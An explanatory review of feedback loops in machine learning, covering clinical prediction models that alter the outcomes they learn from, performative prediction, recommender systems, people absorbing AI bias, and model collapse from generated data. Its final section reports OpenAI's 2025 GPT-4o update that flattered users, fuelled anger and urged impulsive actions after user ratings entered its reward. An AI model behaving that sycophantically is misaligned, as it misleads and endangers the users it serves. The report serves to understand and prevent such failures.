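*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of a self-fulfilling loop, based on the records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients had died. In the simulation, if the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the clinician trusted the prediction, the patient received palliative care and died as a result. The researchers changed each such patient's recorded outcome from survival to death and retrained the model on the altered records.

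In one experiment the model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it wrongly predicted death for a fifth of the survivors. When clinicians always trusted it, the rate kept rising as the updates continued, but the AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, stayed about the same. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as being at higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. The altered records moved the threshold above which the model predicted death but hardly changed how it ranked patients, and the AUC depends only on the ranking.

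Without feedback, a model that the researchers kept updating did much better than one trained on the first two years of data and then left alone, but with feedback the updated model did worse. Refitting on only the past year's data, which earlier research had recommended for keeping up with changes in hospital records, was among the worst ways to update the model, because those data contained a larger share of altered outcomes. The false positive rate rose more slowly when clinicians followed the model only some of the time. The most effective remedy the researchers tested was to discard every new case in which the model had predicted death.

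Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. In it, every wrongly flagged patient died if the clinician trusted the model, whereas many real patients would survive a wrong prediction. The results show how a loop could develop and which measures would miss it, but they can't be used to estimate how fast false alarms would rise in a hospital.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated the self-defeating case with 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. In a set proportion of cases where the model correctly predicted a death, the simulated clinicians prevented it and the record changed to survival. The researchers set each model to catch 90% of deaths. After one retraining, the models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity, the share of survivors for whom they correctly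 raise no alarm.

The preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports that specificity on the Boston data fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, even though clinicians had prevented only 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. The model then raised false alarms for 73% of survivors, up from 56%. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no effect on patients, 0.48 when clinicians prevented 5% of those deaths and 0.41 when they prevented 50%. Preventing ten times as many deaths less than doubled the loss of specificity, so something else probably contributed. One candidate is neglect of patients given the all-clear, which the researchers simulated by changing the outcome to death for 1% of patients correctly predicted to survive, however many deaths clinicians prevented. Performance also fluctuated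 widely from one retraining to the next.

One model could also make another less accurate. A mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the researchers trained it on records from a period when a kidney-injury model was already in use. Preventing a kidney injury can prevent a later death, so the kidney-injury model had changed the outcomes the mortality model learned from. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, because acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other prediction outdated.

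Marking the patients whose care a prediction had changed, or leaving them out of the training data, restored only part of the lost performance. Both remedies also require a hospital to know who those patients are. Vaid recommends in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that health systems promptly start tracking these patients.

Adam and colleagues added deaths to the records in their simulation, while Vaid and colleagues mostly removed them in theirs, yet retraining produced more false alarms in both. A hospital therefore can't tell from a rise in false alarms alone whether its model is causing deaths or preventing them.

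### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can cause harm even if it is never retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and patients with slow-growing tumours live longer. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit and continues treating those who don't.

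Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. In the fast-growing group, 40 survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. In the slow-growing group, 60 survive either way. Under the new rule, 20 fewer patients survive for six months, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival rates between the two groups grows from 20 percentage points to 40.

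Another standard check, calibration, would detect the change. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Here only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. Such a model is useless for deciding whom to treat. Poor calibration after deployment may therefore mean that a model has helped patients or harmed them. Retraining would also remove the miscalibration. The updated model would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance, which is correct under the new rule, and the hospital would keep denying them radiotherapy. The model would be performatively stable, and 20 more patients in every 200 would die.

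Whether a change in AUC is good news depends on whom the hospital treated before. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the possibilities:

| New rule | Before the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk | Nobody was treated | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat patients at high risk | Everybody was treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
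| Treat patients with a good outlook | Nobody was treated | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Everybody was treated | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table holds only when one yes-or-no feature divides the patients and the mix of patients stays the same. The paper offers proofs and a numerical experiment, but no data from real patients. In the experiment, some harmful rules raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even though the treatment was beneficial on average, so the result does not depend on an unusually bad treatment.

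The same reasoning can be used to excuse a poor model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, cites a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, on 38,455 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.63 and the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that such results may look different once one allows for successful treatment. Treatment could explain part of the shortfall, but hardly most of it. If the model would have caught 80 of every 100 cases without treatment, staff would have had to prevent 70 of those 80 for the share caught to fall to 33%.

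### Models in use

Recent studies of deployed models show that predictions can affect outcomes, but do not follow a loop through repeated retraining. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) reports preliminary results from a cluster-randomised trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital patients. The trial randomly assigned groups of patients to have the system or not, and mortality was 35.6% lower with it. If that result holds, the warnings are self-defeating, as their designers intended, because they help prevent the outcomes they predict. A later version trained on those patients without accounting for the warnings would learn from outcomes that the first version had improved.

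*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* (2026) found that the AUC of a model predicting deaths after surgery fell modestly when a hospital put it into use. Clinicians acted on some of its predictions and may have lowered the AUC by preventing deaths. But the new patients also differed from those in the training data, and the study can't separate the two explanations. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) used data from immediately after the new model went live at several American health systems. Those data are well suited to measuring the model's initial performance, but were collected too early to show how its own effects change the next version.

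Hospitals may not be collecting the data a longer study would need. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), a systematic review, found that reports of models in use often had a high risk of bias and might lack a strategy for updating the models. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for such models, does not require researchers to report how predictions and the treatments that follow might affect a model's later performance.

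### People who change their behaviour for a better score

Outcomes may also change because the people a model scores act, not only because an institution acts on its predictions. Pagan and colleagues call this an adversarial loop, and researchers also call it strategic classification. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms before leaving hospital because high-risk patients get extra follow-up care. Fraudsters similarly change their methods in response to detection systems.

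In the standard model, a person with features *x* chooses new features *x′* to maximise the benefit of the score minus the cost of the change. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with credit records for 18,357 people. Applicants wanted a low predicted risk of default and could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. The cost was the squared size of the change divided by 2ε, so a larger ε made changes cheaper. The best response is then

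*x′* = *x* − εθ

for those three features, where θ holds the weights that the lender's model gives them. With ε = 0.5 and a weight of 2, for example, everyone lowers that feature by 1. The changes did not affect whether anyone repaid.

Everyone makes the same change in this simulation because changing their records is equally hard for all of them. Predicted risks fall, but the ranking of applicants stays the same despite their effort. With real borrowers, those who could change their records most easily would move ahead of the others without becoming any more likely to repay. If a change did make people more likely to repay, as paying off a debt might, both the lender and the borrower could gain.

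Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. A variant that adjusts the model one small step at a time also settled for small values of ε, although none of the values tested met the theorem's condition for that variant. Retraining may therefore settle even when the conditions that guarantee it do not hold.

A lender can instead anticipate the reaction and choose the rule that will work best once applicants have responded. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, and Perdomo and colleagues show that it is the same as a performatively optimal model. To find it, the lender must know what applicants want and how much money or effort each change would take. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) identifies this requirement as the main difference between the game-theoretic approach and performative prediction, which leaves out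 people's motives and assumes only that the data respond smoothly to the model.

### The theory's assumptions

The guarantee that retraining settles depends on ε, and developers rarely know its value. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the decision-maker does not know *D*(θ) either, so a developer can retrain without knowing whether the process will settle. *Performative Learning Theory* replaces part of this missing knowledge with the share of people in a sample who respond to a prediction, which can be observed. If 120 of 1,000 sampled drivers changed their route because of a forecast, the response rate is 12%, and the paper uses that rate to bound the model's error across the whole population. The company still has to determine which drivers changed their route because of the forecast and not for some other reason, which is a separate measurement problem.

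The theory also assumes that the population responds fully before the next retraining, and that the same model always produces the same data. Neither is likely in lending, where a default can take years to happen and then stays on the borrower's record after the lender has changed its model. When the population responds slowly, a short trial can make a loop look much weaker than it is. In the price example, suppose the average price moves only halfway to its new level in each round. When the forecast rises from 0 to 10, the price rises to 12.5 instead of 15. Someone who measured the response after that round would estimate it at 0.25 for each unit of the forecast instead of 0.5, and would expect the loop to settle at about 13.3. It would still settle at 20, but more slowly.

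Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of this kind can also be treated as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own successive actions. That approach can represent a population that changes over time, but it loses much of the structure their proofs rely on.

Earlier work on performative prediction places a condition on the loss that excludes most neural networks. The condition also concerns the model's parameters, although people react to its predictions, and two networks with very different parameters can give everyone the same score. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore assumes that the data depend on the predictions, and looks for a stable classifier under that assumption.

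Another line of work considers only cases where a person's outcome depends on their features and on the prediction made about them. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls this outcome performativity. One example is a pupil who gets extra help after a warning. Researchers can study such cases by comparing similar people who received different predictions, provided that no hidden factor explains the difference. This approach does not fit traffic, where a driver's journey time depends on what the forecast told everyone else.

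Even with complete data, retraining on a finite sample is harder than the basic theorem suggests. The proof by Perdomo and colleagues requires ε to be below half the original limit, and the number of cases required in each round grows exponentially with the number of features. A hospital model with dozens of features could not meet that requirement. The model might still settle, but the hospital would have to find out by observing what happens to its patients.

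## Loops that run through people's choices and judgement

While a hospital model changes outcomes through the treatment that doctors choose, a recommender system changes what its own users choose. It lists the available items for each user in order of score, highest first. Users look mostly at the top of the list, so most of their clicks go there. The platform treats the clicks as evidence of what people like and trains the next model on them. An item near the bottom gets few clicks even if many people would enjoy it, so the next model ranks it low again.

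Suppose a platform has two new videos, A and B, and one in ten people who notice either video clicks on it. The platform has no data on them yet and arbitrarily lists A first and B second. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) approximates the effect of position by multiplying an item's appeal by *n*⁻⁰·⁸, where *n* is its place in the list. Second place is then worth about 57% of first place. If 1,000 people a day notice the top video, A gets 100 clicks a day and B gets about 57. After ten days A has 1,000 clicks and B has about 570, so a model that ranks by clicks keeps A on top.

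This effect of placement on clicks is called position bias, and it can hide differences in quality. B would have to be more than 1.74 (2⁰·⁸) times as appealing as A to overtake it from second place. On a longer page, other videos might push B down to fifth place, where it would get only 28 clicks a day.

### Popularity, similarity and taste

People who worry about this loop may mean any of three effects. Popular items may gain exposure, so that a few titles take a larger share of all viewing. Users' consumption may become more alike. Users' preferences may change.

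Recommendations can make people's choices more alike without making one item more popular than the others or changing anyone's taste. If a platform recommends one film to half its users and a different film to the rest, choices within each half become more alike, but neither film becomes more popular than the other. People's tastes may also stay the same, because they may watch a film simply because it was the first one they were shown.

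The variety in what one person consumes is separate from how much people differ from each other. Suppose ten people each watch only their own favourite genre, and a recommender then gets all of them to watch the same ten genres. Each person's viewing is now more varied, but the differences between them have disappeared. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites research in which traditional algorithms made users more alike without much reducing the variety of what each one consumed. It also cites evidence that broad categories can hide narrowing. For example, someone whose feed contains both sport and music may be seeing only one club and one singer.

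### What simulations predict

Chaney and colleagues gave 100 simulated users fixed preferences, so the recommender could change their behaviour but not their tastes. They measured how similarly two users behaved by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number that either had consumed. If two people have each watched ten films and four are the same, the overlap is 4/16, or 25%. The researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's preferences.

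When they trained each algorithm only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained in every round, all the algorithms except random recommendation pushed the overlap above the ideal level, with no matching gain in how much users benefited. The users who benefited least had generally become most like their nearest neighbour. Matrix factorisation, which infers tastes from patterns in past choices, made users about as alike as an algorithm that matched the attributes of items to each user's profile, but it concentrated consumption on fewer items.

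Pagan and colleagues let preferences change in one of their simulations. A user's interest in an item rose when the system recommended it and fell when it did not. Users who were fairly interested at the start became very interested, and the others lost interest. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that every recommendation changes users' interest. In their outcome loop, by contrast, recommendations made clicks more likely but left interest unchanged. A platform that records only clicks would struggle to tell these two cases apart.

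A third run shows that a recommender can be slow to correct wrong predictions about what people like. The recommender recorded reactions only to items it had recommended. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group that liked the item, but stayed inaccurate much longer for the other group. Predictions for that second group eventually improved because random noise in the data occasionally led the recommender to show them the item.

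More recent simulations start from real purchase and listening records. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that when users follow recommendations more often, each person's purchases become more varied, while variety across the whole population falls sharply. Whether users become more alike depends on the algorithm. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from Amazon and the music site Last.fm, finds that the increase in individual variety depends on how one makes the comparison. At the end of a simulation, users who relied more on recommendations could have more varied consumption than those who relied on them less. But over the course of each simulation, individual variety fell with every algorithm in both data sets.

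The recommender may not have caused all of that fall in variety. How often users followed recommendations mainly affected the level of variety, not its long-term trend. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were already popular or ones they had chosen before, which could narrow their consumption even without recommendations.

### What happens on real platforms

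In a large experiment at Netflix, improvements to the recommender made viewing less concentrated on popular titles, contrary to the prediction. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender from the start of the experiment, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements moved recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones. Titles in the less popular half of the catalogue hardly gained. An index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all titles, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Subscribers with the newer system also played 1.2% more distinct titles.

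Aridor and colleagues explain this by how much data each title generates. A recommender favours popular titles when it has too little data on the others, and a better algorithm can find the right audience for a title from fewer viewings. That would weaken the loop in the example of the two videos. But both groups had a recommender that learned from viewing data, so the experiment can't show what would happen without one. It also didn't test whether subscribers became more alike or changed their tastes. All the researchers worked at Netflix.

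Older algorithms may well have the effect critics fear. According to the model in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), replacing Netflix's recommender with matrix factorisation would cut engagement by 4%, and replacing it with a popularity ranking would cut engagement by 12%. Either change would make consumption much less varied. Since matrix factorisation is one of the methods Chaney and colleagues simulated, their results may not carry over to the systems large platforms now use.

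An experiment on a Chinese short-video platform gives more direct evidence of a running loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week in 2022 when the platform promoted short clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' scores for a random tenth of users until each had been shown one. Each user therefore saw at most one boosted clip, while the platform serves the average user about 400 videos a day.

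Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the boosted group and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. Recommendations had also shifted towards games and anime and away from videos about books and cars. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had underestimated users' interest in celebrity content and adjusted their feeds once the clips revealed it.

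They did not observe the model's updates, and one result fits their explanation poorly. Over those eight weeks, the share of recommendations that went to celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%, compared with 3.9% for games. Perhaps people who stayed up later watched different things, and the recommender learned from that. In either case, a small change to the ranking altered behaviour, and the feed remained different after the change ended.

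### Whether opinions change

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants on a site built to resemble YouTube. In three of them, people chose videos about gun control or the minimum wage from sets of four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four matched the political side of the video they had just watched, and for others the split was even. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the study can't rule out effects from months of use.

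*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment, which randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 Americans took part, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right?*. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way did not reverse the shift. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after moving to the chronological feed. That may explain why an earlier study, which switched off Facebook's algorithm, found no political effect.

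On X, the loop changed both users' opinions and a lasting input, the list of accounts they follow. The experiment does not show that opinions became more alike or more extreme, and it found no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

Even when tastes stay the same, clicks are an imperfect record of them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 American users and called engagement at best an indirect proxy for users' stated values. An earlier audit of the same platform, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that posts ranked by engagement left readers with a worse view of their political opponents than posts in chronological order did. A recommender trained on engagement can therefore get better at predicting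 clicks while moving further from what its users say they want.

### People who learn an AI's bias

Experts who work with an AI may also come to share its errors. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

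Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as "more sad". The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When they trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, its own bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every array as "more sad". The faces no longer helped predict the label, so the more common label was always the better guess.

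Another 50 people then did the task with the network, giving their own answer, seeing the network's, and then having the chance to change theirs. When the network's answer differed, they switched 33% of the time, compared with 11% in a separate group that saw other people's answers. Their initial answers also changed, although they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that array. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% at baseline to 56.3%, and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. The effect size was *d* = 0.84, or 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. In the group that saw human answers, it was 0.10, and the change was not statistically significant.

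The human answers were less biased than the AI's, at about 55% "more sad", so the comparison mixes the strength of the bias with people's trust in AI. Glickman and Sharot separated the two by misleading some participants about whose answers they saw:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 |
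| People | AI | 2.5 |
| People | Another person | 0.9 |

Both the answers themselves and the belief that they came from an AI contributed to the bias that people learned over time.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was moving right. An algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 points raised participants' bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points (*d* = 0.28). An accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (*d* = 0.32). The two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

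In a third experiment, with 100 participants, some people looked at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise (*d* = 0.46 for the difference between the groups).

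In the experiment with faces, an initial human bias of 3.1 points led to a 6.4-point rise in bias among a new group of people, which suggests a loop gain of about 2 for one pass. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the new group's answers, so nobody knows whether a second pass would have amplified the bias again. They also did not test how long the effect lasts. The faces were hard to judge and appeared only briefly, so a specialist with more time and better evidence might rely less on the AI.

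### When a reviewer's decision becomes a label

Many organisations have a person check an AI's output and then use that person's decision as a training label. Suppose an insurer's model wrongly flags 100 honest claims as fraud. Reviewers would clear all 100 if they didn't see the flags, but seeing them, they accept a third, about as often as participants switched their answers in the experiment with faces. The next training set then contains 33 honest claims labelled "fraud". If the insurer measures the model against these labels, it counts only 67 of the 100 mistakes.

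Human review therefore weakens the loop only to the extent that reviewers correct the model's errors rather than copy them. The number of reviewers matters less than whether they have evidence from outside the model, such as a receipt or a call to the repair shop. The same problem arises when a chatbot is trained on ratings from users whose beliefs it has influenced.

### Remedies and what they cost

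A recommender can explore by showing some items at random. If the platform shuffled the two videos in the earlier example, each would get about 79 clicks a day and the false difference would disappear. However, random recommendations also show people more things they don't want. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* estimates that fully random recommendations at Netflix would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase the variety of what people watch. If the loss is proportional, randomising 5% of recommendations would reduce engagement by 0.8%. In fields such as medicine, a random choice can do far more harm.

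Exploration also helps a system pursue whatever goal it already has. Luo and colleagues describe the sleep campaign as forced exploration. The platform's recommender, built to maximise use, ended up keeping people awake longer.

Correcting for position leaves most of the ranking as it is. The platform divides each item's clicks by the relative attention its position receives, a form of inverse-probability weighting. B's 57 clicks divided by 0.57 equal 100, the same as A's. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users better off and less alike, even with repeated retraining.

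The correction works only if the platform knows how much attention each place gets. If it assumed 80% for second place instead of 57%, it would credit B with 72 clicks, and B would still look worse than A. To measure attention reliably, the platform has to swap some items at random, which brings back some of the drawbacks of exploration. The corrected figures are also noisier, as with the lender's weighted records, because the same formula counts one click on an item in 50th place as 23 clicks.

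Where people review an AI's output, an organisation can collect labels from people who have not seen that output. An insurer with 10,000 claims a month would need 500 extra reviews a month to do this for 5% of them. The reviewers would also lose any help from the AI on those claims, and in the experiment with dots, people became more accurate when they worked with an accurate algorithm.

Hiding the output on selected cases may not be enough. The participants who judged faces became biased even in the answers they gave before seeing each AI response, because they had learned from earlier rounds. Independent labels would have to come from people who never use the tool, which is expensive where specialists are scarce. Those people also have their own biases, and in the experiment with faces the network amplified a human bias of only 3 points.

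## Loops that run through generated text and user ratings

Text produced by a language model can return to a model by more routes than a score or a ranking can. Developers may train the next version on it, users may rate it, websites may publish it where a search tool will find it, and the program that runs the model may keep it in a conversation or a file. Only some of these routes change the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

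| Route | What returns | Path back | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated training data | Text or images that a model produced | Developers collect them and train on them | Yes |
| User ratings | People's verdicts on the model's replies | Training rewards the kind of reply that people rated highly | Yes |
| Web search | Pages that contain or describe earlier outputs | A search tool copies them into the model's input | No |
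| Context and memory | Earlier replies, notes and results of actions | The program feeds them back during the same task or a later one | No |

Whether an EU duty written for systems that keep learning covers loops that leave the weights alone is open to argument.

### Training on generated data

Model collapse is the damage that builds up when each generation of a generative model trains on the previous generation's output. The simplest case is a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has only two parameters, the mean μ and the variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean). Each round, someone draws *n* numbers from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old one.

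The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It sets the new mean to the sample's average, *x̄*, and the new variance to the average squared distance from *x̄*. This variance tends to be slightly too small, because *x̄* lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. For any sample,

Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² = Σ(*xᵢ* − μ)² − *n*(*x̄* − μ)².

The first term on the right averages *n*σ², because each of the *n* squared distances averages σ². The average of *n* independent numbers has a variance of σ²/*n*, so the second term averages *n* × σ²/*n* = σ². The difference is (*n* − 1)σ², and dividing by *n* gives

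expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*)σ².

With 100 numbers a round, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each time. After 100 rounds, 0.99¹⁰⁰ of it is left, or about 37%.

Most runs lose more than that. Chance typically moves each fitted variance up or down by about 14%, and a rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 98% (1.14 × 0.86), a further loss of about 1% a round. The median run therefore keeps about 13% of the original variance after 100 rounds, and a few runs with large variances pull the average up to 37%. Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which removes the first loss but not the second. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) used that corrected formula and proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1.

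A finite sample can also miss rare cases. If 3% of the photographs in a collection show an unusual bird, a random sample of 100 has a 5% chance of containing none. A model that learned only from that sample would have no basis for producing the bird, and neither would any model trained on its output. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

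Researchers tested the effect of training on generated text using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they trained on a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the collection, and the next generation trained on those continuations. When later generations received none of the original text, perplexity (roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step) rose from 20 to 28. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

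In the bell-curve example, each round's data replace the data before them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that data on the web accumulate instead. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and either replaced the old set or added to it. With replacement, the error on test stories rose over the rounds. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. The larger training set did not explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the data that protected these models came from outside the loop but not from people.

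Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear regression. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With accumulation, the output of round *i* is a small part of the whole, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/*i*². The total error therefore stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64.

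That proof concerns random errors, which partly cancel out, but a bias that always points the same way can still grow. Suppose that each model adds δ to the bias in its training data, as in Taori and Hashimoto's analysis of photo tags. Once *i* equal batches have accumulated, the next one raises the average bias by δ/(*i* + 1). These increases add up to δ(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows slowly but has no upper limit. A collection of 100 batches, of which only the first is real, would have an average bias of about 4.2δ, compared with 99δ if each batch had replaced the one before.

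When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the test with models that generate faces, the error still rose slowly under accumulation. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender but no longer in details such as glasses.

By 2025, much of the dispute was about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to an increase without limit. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 reply, expect no catastrophic rise in overall error, because existing internet data remains available after a model is trained.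 They do expect models to lose some rare content, often to the disadvantage of minority groups, but can't estimate how much.

Later theoretical work has clarified when models collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases, outside those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model that trains entirely on another model's output need not collapse if the other model learns only from stable sources.

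Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, returned to the normal distribution and assumed that nobody can tell real data from generated data. If the process starts with 100 real samples and keeps all its data, the expected variance never falls more than 2% below the true value, even if all later data are generated. If it discards old data, the expected variance falls by 63% in 100 rounds. If it keeps all its data and every new batch contains a fixed share of real data, however small, the fitted curve eventually approaches the true one.

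Convergence slows, however, once more than half of each batch is generated. With batches of equal size that are 90% generated, halving the squared error of the mean takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when most of the data are real. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that the share of new online articles written mainly by AI has stayed near 50% for over a year. That is close to the threshold, but a result for a bell curve is a poor guide to how fast a language model would degrade, and developers filter the text they collect.

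*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more pessimistic, claiming that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. The first claim is plausible if any lasting loss of quality counts as collapse. The second does not hold for the normal distribution, where fresh real data gradually correct the estimate.

### User ratings as a training signal

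User ratings create a feedback loop in which a chatbot indirectly influences its own training. Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If one of those signals comes from user ratings, the model's replies affect the ratings that later change its weights.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and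 thumbs-down clicks, and others concerned memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 in user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward for each reply is a weighted average of its two scores.

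| Change | Weight of user ratings | Main signal's score for flattery | Reward for honest reply | Reward for flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Ratings count for more | 30% | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Main signal is more lenient | 20% | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Both | 30% | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

A developer who tested the two changes separately would see the honest reply win both times. Only the combination rewards flattery.

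OpenAI's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users seemed to like it. The A/B test used ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured the same approval that training had rewarded, and a flattering model could do well on both.

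OpenAI has since said that it will treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer trial might have revealed those changes, but only if OpenAI had measured something other than approval.

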